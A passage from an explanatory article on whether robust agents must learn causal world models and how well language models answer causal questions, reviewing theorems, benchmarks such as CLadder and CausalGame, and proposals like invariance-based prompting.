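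The second theorem shows that under certain conditions, one can decode the approximate effects of each action from the agent's memory. The main condition is already close to this conclusion, since it requires the memory to contain enough information to predict the value of each action for a set of test goals about what happens at the next step.

An experiment tested the first theorem in a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent must reach either the upper or the lower arm, and in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped without warning.

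| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Short window of recent steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network | 75% to 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, also told | 78% |

Always choosing the same arm would succeed half the time, but the agent without memory often failed to commit to either arm at the fork. On an agent's first visit to the fork, its internal state contained no information about the controls. After an agent with memory had tried one arm and returned, a simple classifier could predict from its state whether the controls were swapped, with 97% to 100% accuracy. The recurrent network succeeded at most 78% of the time even when given information about the controls, so its remaining failures probably came from training difficulties.

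*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that already has a causal model. The planner tracks the probability of each combination of current state and shift, which lets it use the model when the shift is unknown. This doesn't show that an agent must have a causal model.

### Decisions that change the environment

The original theorem covers prediction but excludes most control problems, such as driving, where a car's movements affect the traffic around it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that it also holds for agents whose actions affect their environment. They also extend it to environments with several agents and identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others.

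Their workshop paper illustrates the extension's assumptions with a controller that decides whether to run a sprinkler. The controller observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using water. To apply the algorithm, an observer must already know the direct effects of the decision, what else causes them, and their probabilities. Here, that means knowing how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass. The algorithm can then recover the rest of the model, such as how the month affects the rain.

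This version also requires the agent to be optimal under every mixture of local interventions. The computation needed to extract the model can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations of values, so a model that is recoverable in principle may be impractical to extract.

### Many goals in one environment

An agent can also be general in the sense of achieving many different goals in a fixed environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent's policy determines a predictive model of the environment, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action.

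The proof again uses the point where a decision switches. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part on 70% of attempts. The robot must make 100 attempts, and its first action must commit it to either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A competent robot chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is below 70 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 70 or higher. We can therefore infer the success rate from the value of $k$ at which its choice changes.

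Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in a goal, and suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If a transition has probability $p$ and the recovered model puts it at $\hat p$, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a transition probability of 70% and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 7 percentage points when $n = 101$ and 0.7 points when $n = 10{,}001$. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent must have a fairly accurate model if the goals are long enough. Its limit is 2 points when $n = 10{,}001$. But if an agent only pursues immediate outcomes, even an optimal policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

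Richens and colleagues tested this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved that low average regret over a suitable set of goals is enough, even if the agent chooses some actions at random. When the agent can't observe the full state, his results concern what it must remember rather than the full transition model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the theorem to random choices and partial observation, using a smaller set of much simpler goals.

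A transition model contains less causal information than the model in the 2024 theorem. Suppose that after one of an agent's actions, the four combinations of gate and field occur the next morning with the probabilities in the table above. The agent can use these probabilities to plan for any goal, whether the gate controls the water or the water moves the gate. But if someone fixes the gate shut, the field will be dry on 70% of days in one case and 40% in the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

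The transition model contains some causal information. Nayebi points out that it is enough to answer level-2 questions about the agent's own actions, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention. It doesn't determine how variables within the same state affect one another, and it isn't generally enough to answer level-3 questions, such as what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

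### Does the agent use the model?

These theorems show that someone can calculate a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent represents the model internally or uses it to make decisions.

In the gate example, an agent could store the switching points 5/7, 5/9 and 5/6 in a table and compare them with $q$. It would guess correctly under each of those three mixtures without any internal representation of a gate. The table still contains the same information as the probabilities, since the scoring rule lets anyone convert one into the other. In a large environment, a table covering every shift would be enormous, which makes it more plausible that a successful agent stores something closer to a causal model. But this is an argument about efficiency, and the theorem does not prove it. Richens and colleagues say their 2025 result shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that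 the agent uses it for planning.

Answering that question requires looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt mention a study of a network that learned to predict legal moves in the game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is evidence that the network used the representation.

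An agent that is not robust to shifts may still have an accurate causal model. It might plan badly, and its decisions would then fail the regret condition.

### Robustness to only a few shifts

Most real systems face far fewer shifts than the theorem requires. Suppose an agent only has to handle two shifts, the gate fixed shut and the gate fixed open. A table with two entries, "dry" for shut and "flooded" for open, gives it zero regret. Because the guesses differ, an observer can infer that the gate affects the field, but not by how much. If the field were dry on 70% of days with the gate shut and 60% with it open, "dry" would be the best guess in both cases, and an observer couldn't tell from the guesses whether the gate affects the field.

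Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If a hospital's risk score works well at three other hospitals, for example, whether it must have learned anything causal depends on how the hospitals differ. If they differ only in their patients' ages, and age is an input, the score may need only the conditional probabilities in its training data.

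## Can a model trained on text answer causal questions?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This looks like learning from observation alone, since the model sets no variables and runs no trials. In 2018 Judea Pearl argued that such learning can't get past level 1, association. He changed part of this argument after trying ChatGPT in 2023.

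### Pearl's argument and his revision

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) asks what will happen to sales if a shop doubles a price. Sales records alone aren't enough to predict this, because customers may react differently than they did to earlier price rises, which happened in other market conditions. Pearl also rejects the argument that deep learning does more than fit curves because developers check their models on held-out data, replying that the choice of objective makes no difference as long as the system makes "no reference to the world outside the data".

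In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl whether this was still true. Pearl replied that he had overlooked one possibility, that "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had given ChatGPT a puzzle about a firing squad in which a captain signals, two soldiers shoot, and the prisoner dies, and had asked whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had not fired. After several prompts, ChatGPT answered that the second soldier's shot would still have killed the prisoner.

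Pearl cautioned that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that someone who asked about a different problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations, would have to prompt it again from scratch.

### Why text can contain answers that records lack

The drug in the earlier example kills more patients than it saves, although treated patients have the higher survival rate in the hospital's records. A model trained only on these records cannot work out that treating everyone would lower survival. If the training data also includes one sentence reporting that in a randomized trial 25% of patients survived with the drug and 40% without it, the model can answer the level-2 question by repeating that sentence.

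This is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which says that level-1 data about a system almost never determine the answers to higher-level questions about the same system. The sentence is level-1 data about what people write, but it reports an intervention on a different system, the patients.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls one structural causal model "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions on the second. In the paper's example, one model describes countries. National wealth influences both chocolate consumption and the number of Nobel laureates, but chocolate has no effect on prizes. With the probabilities chosen for the example, a quarter of all countries have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. The meta model contains a single variable, which is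 the causal graph of the country model. Anyone who reads that graph can see that making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many laureates at a quarter.

An encyclopedia can do the same job as the second model, but only if it is accurate. The same text could describe a real trial or an invented one, and the text alone may not show which. Learning about interventions by reading therefore requires an assumption about how reliable the writers are.

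### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models only recite causal knowledge. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and giving that fact as the answer minimizes the training error. They accept that checking what was in the data is nearly impossible, so they test how well the models answer.

Zečević and colleagues gave language models chains of causes, such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", and asked whether A causes C. Without worked examples, GPT-3 answered 45% of the 20 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 100%. They warn that GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, because an earlier version of their paper was already public. With worked examples, GPT-3 also reached 100%. Two other models improved to 75% and 80%, but mostly by giving the same answer every time, and a model that always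 answers "yes" would score 75%.

Another test asked six questions using invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all six correctly, and GPT-3 none. Because the words were invented, GPT-4 can't have recited the answers from its training text. It may have learned from other text that causes can be chained together, and applied that rule to the premises in the question. If this counts as recitation, then so does much of what people learn at school. The recitation conjecture is plausible for isolated facts like the effect of altitude on temperature, but it doesn't explain how a model handles new premises.

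### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A stronger reply to the parrot argument is that a model might learn from text how to find causes, and then do so in a system nobody has described. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with an agent that learned only by imitation.

The agent's world has five variables, A to E, connected by a causal graph that changes in every episode. An episode has two phases:

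1. **Experiment:** the agent has five steps, enough to set each variable once and see how the others respond.
2. **Goal:** the agent is told which variable to make as large as possible, and earns a reward according to its value.

The training data came from an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the graph and then took the best action. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions without acting itself. D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any training episode. In the test episodes, where the agent could act, the strongest influence on E came through D. The network had a separate input and action for each variable, so its design did not imply that what works for A and B should also work for D and E.

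The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating the action that had produced the largest value or relying on correlations. Follow-up experiments showed that it had to intervene at test time rather than just watch. In a version with ten variables, where only five mattered in each episode, it also learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination was absent from training.

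Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text. Chinchilla had to work out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four example episodes, whose answers were drawn from only two of these properties. Chinchilla could then identify the third property when it was the answer in a new episode, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

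Explanations also helped when the data were ambiguous. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations can supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl argued was necessary.

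These results refute the view that a passive learner can only repeat the causal links it has seen. They do not show that the agent could have answered questions about the new graph without experimenting. The experiments also used small graphs without cycles, and the training data showed an expert at work. Lampinen and colleagues write that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." They think the internet offers similar data in scientific articles and in accounts of how people tracked down a bug.

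### Interventional data of the model's own

Current models also learn by acting. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. A model with tools can also experiment in the middle of a task. If a program crashes, the model can change only one line and run the program again. This change is an intervention on the program, and the result is level-2 evidence.

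A complete log of a language model's actions contains everything that could have influenced both the action and the outcome, because each action depends only on the model's input and a random draw. Hospital records may be missing some of this information. A doctor may choose a treatment because of something they noticed but never wrote down, which becomes a hidden confounder.

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning puts a machine at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has tried two chess moves many times can determine which is better, but he says it can't infer anything about a third move, or about the combined effect of two interventions it has only tried separately. This seems too strong for chess, where programs routinely evaluate positions they have not encountered before. The claim is logically right, though, because two drugs that are each safe alone may be dangerous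 together, and separate trials would not show this. To predict the combined effect, a model needs some assumption about how the mechanisms combine.

An agent can also run only the experiments its tools allow. It can rerun code repeatedly, for example, but it can't randomly assign patients to treatments. Benchmarks for this ability are recent. *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates how agents acquire causal evidence and act on it. *CausalGame* (2026) tests agents' causal thinking in games. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 on it, compared with 58.4 for GPT-5.5 and 58.3 for the smaller GPT-5 mini, with margins of error of about 9 and 11 points on the last two scores.

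### CLadder and its shortcuts

Most tests of causal reasoning give the model all the information it needs in the question. The best known is CLadder (2023), in which a program generates each yes-or-no question from a causal graph and a set of probabilities. The questions are divided into three levels. A level-1 question might be whether students who drink more coffee get better marks, a level-2 question whether making them drink coffee would improve their marks, and a level-3 question whether a particular student would have done worse without coffee. *CRAwDAD* (2025) lists 3,160 CLadder questions at each of the first two levels and 3,792 at the third.

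The first results were poor. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing, and GPT-4 answered 62.0%. Prompting GPT-4 to follow the steps of a causal analysis raised its accuracy from 63.0% to 83.4% at level 1, but only from 62.8% to 67.5% at level 2.

Another early benchmark, Corr2Cause, tests whether models can infer the direction of causation from correlations. Chang (2026) notes in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* that models did badly on it, and suggests that the task may be ill-posed. Correlations often don't determine the direction, as with the river gate and the flooded field.

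Current reasoning models regularly score over 90% on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. Many level-2 questions give the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, then ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers almost always gives the right answer, whatever the graph. In the drug example, the same comparison would make a harmful drug appear to save lives.

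Clarke and colleagues ran several checks:

- A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% using only superficial features of the questions.
- Four open language models started at between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 CLadder questions they all exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they all exceeded 94%. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion.
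- Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers deleted the background conditions, the description of the causal graph or both.
- Models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with a similar design.

They think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the questions in their training data. The evidence is very strong that the benchmark can be solved without causal reasoning. It is weaker on where the models learned the shortcut of comparing the two numbers, because a model that had never seen CLadder might also use it. It also doesn't show that these models can't reason causally, because a test that never penalizes the shortcut can't distinguish a model that uses it from one that doesn't. A better test would keep the numbers the same and change only the graph, so that the right answer reverses.

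### Counterfactuals in 2026

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that advanced models do very well on simple counterfactuals, which change one premise in a short story, but are weaker when an event has several causes of different strengths. Zhao, Yan and Hu also find few benchmarks on interventions.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as how the world would differ if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no single right answer, so half of the score is the share of an answer's causal links that its own text supports, and the other half is based on a list of points that a good answer to that question should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.3%. GPT-5.4 marked all the answers, so a preference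 for the style of a closely related model could have helped GPT-5.5.

Chang's benchmark has 454 short cases and lets models answer that a case is undecided. At level 3, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75% of the invalid counterfactual claims, and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%. GPT-5.2 did not endorse the rest, but answered in 92% of the level-3 cases that the claim depended on further information. It gave this answer less often when a second program sent back answers that did not follow from the model's own reasoning. The program had no access to the correct answers, so GPT-5.2 had probably worked out more than its first answers showed. Hedging is sometimes correct at level 3, where even complete experimental results may leave a question open, but a model that hedges in almost every case isn't distinguishing open cases from settled ones.

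### Training on simulated causal worlds

It is hard to train a model to answer counterfactual questions because real data rarely contain the answers. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses artificial worlds instead. A language model writes a structural causal model as a computer program, adding one variable at a time. Running the program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual.

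They used these programs to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They had it attempt each question and trained it further on its correct attempts, starting with worlds of two variables and working up to eight. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model could not rely on facts from its earlier training. The table shows its accuracy on new worlds, some with meaningless names and some with medical ones. A correct answer must give the value of every variable, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

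| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The improvement on medical worlds is evidence against a general form of Pearl's caution, that a language model must start from scratch on each new topic. The model had practised only on nonsense words, but some of what it learned carried over to medical worlds and to descriptions in ordinary language. The gain was 24 points on familiar material and 13 on medical material, so the distribution shift removed about half of the benefit.

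The questions include the complete causal model, so they test whether a language model can calculate with known mechanisms, not whether it can discover them. An agent allowed to run code could answer them by executing the program.

### Withholding a conclusion

Outside benchmarks, the evidence is often too weak to support any causal conclusion. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models' answers acknowledge this. Its six scenarios describe companies adopting generative AI, each with a correlation that could have another explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Four models received the same statistics under two prompts, one asking for an academic assessment and the other for practical advice.

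The four models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, they declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials in the academic setting, but in 7% to 18% of trials in the practical setting. When the prompt asked for concrete recommendations or for reasons to justify a decision, only one of 200 responses remained cautious.

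Okumura then asked the models to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", and their answers became cautious again in 71% to 100% of cases. The models can evidently distinguish correlation from causation. However, the follow-up hints at what is wrong, and a manager who doesn't already suspect a problem would have no reason to send it.

The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.6 Sol, which Clarke and colleagues evaluated. Developers have since released stronger models, so the low scores are not evidence that current models lack these abilities.

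### Likelihood and truth

Okumura's models gave different answers to the same evidence depending on who seemed to be asking. In *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026), Lopez-Paz argues that such instability is a better sign of error than low probability. Language models learn by maximum likelihood, which makes the training text as probable as possible, but he argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

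A statement doesn't have to be probable to be true. Improbable things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery or developing a rare disease. This part of the argument shows that probability and truth are different, but not that likelihood training goes wrong. A model that gives every lottery ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning is correct, even though one ticket wins.

The other half of the argument is stronger. If the training text repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained by maximum likelihood will learn to predict "Berlin", which is the right answer by the maximum likelihood criterion. People reject the claim because encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers all contradict it. Lopez-Paz borrows the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer or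 measuring instrument. For text, this means that a true statement should hold across independent sources.

He also points out that likelihood can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose one model gives the right answer to each of two yes-or-no questions a probability of 49%. It gets both wrong, with an average loss of $-\ln 0.49 = 0.71$. A second model gives the right answers probabilities of 99% and 1%. It gets one question right, but its average loss is higher, at 2.3.

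### A proposed procedure

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looked for stability across training environments and had limited success. Lopez-Paz proposes to look for it when a language model answers a question, with different prompts in place of environments:

1. Take a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
3. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
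4. Give it all the answers and ask what is invariant across them.
5. Optionally, train the model on the result.

For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be a rheumatologist's, a haematologist's and an endocrinologist's. An existing method, self-consistency, puts the same question to the model repeatedly and takes a majority vote. The new procedure varies the context and keeps only what the answers share, which may be something no single prompt made likely. If the answers share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

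Lopez-Paz expects this to work better than IRM because text contains more information than a label. The label "waterbird" alone doesn't show whether a model relied on the water in the background, but a written explanation may, if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

The proposal is a sketch, and the paper contains no experiments on it. Lopez-Paz states several limits. The result can only be as good as the perspectives the model generates, and nobody can say in advance which ones are admissible. If there are too many perspectives, they may have no meaningful content in common. Most seriously, one model's answers in different roles are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal the effect of a prompt's wording, but not an error found throughout the training data. Finding such an error would require other models, outside documents or experiments.

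The choice of perspectives matters even when the model makes no errors. The right dose of a medicine differs between a child and an adult, so a procedure that treated age as irrelevant would discard correct answers. Okumura's scenarios would suit the method better, because evidence for a causal claim is equally strong whether a professor or a manager asks about it.

### The scaling reply

Lopez-Paz considers the scaling hypothesis the main objection. Under this hypothesis, a model given enough data would see every correlation in every environment, including those where the correlation breaks, so ordinary training would be enough. He compares this to physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that laws of nature would matter less to someone who had a complete description of every event they would ever encounter.

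This reply is partly right, since pooling sufficiently varied photographs can already make empirical risk minimization drop the background rule. Text may have a further advantage because it often indicates its source. Suppose that 900 pages from one network of websites name Berlin as the capital of France, while ten independent sources name Paris on ten pages each. Without context, a model fit to these pages would give Berlin a probability of 90%. But to predict text well, it must also learn that encyclopedias name Paris, since this lowers its loss on encyclopedias. Maximum likelihood thus teaches the model which sources give which answer, but it doesn't determine which answer the model should give when someone simply asks for the capital of France.

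The weak point of the reply is the word "every", because sixty features that can each be present or absent have more than a billion billion combinations. A model may not need to see them all, but it can memorize a few exceptions and keep using the shortcut. Lopez-Paz also answers that the world keeps producing new environments, so models will always meet cases their training did not cover. His example is a network trained to add three-digit binary numbers. It can reach zero loss and still fail on four digits, because the training data fit both the general method and one that works only for three digits.

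An experiment could separate the two views by fixing the total amount of training text and varying the number of contexts in which a shortcut fails. Researchers would train some models by maximum likelihood alone and others with an added invariance requirement, then test both in kinds of context absent from training. If the scaling reply is right, the difference in test performance should vanish as the training contexts become more varied, but if Lopez-Paz is right, some of it should remain however varied they are.

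His prompting procedure calls the model many times for each question, so it needs a separate comparison with self-consistency, using the same number of calls. Questions with a common wrong answer would be the most informative, since self-consistency's majority vote would tend to repeat the mistake. If varying the perspective did no better than asking the same question again, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from invariance.
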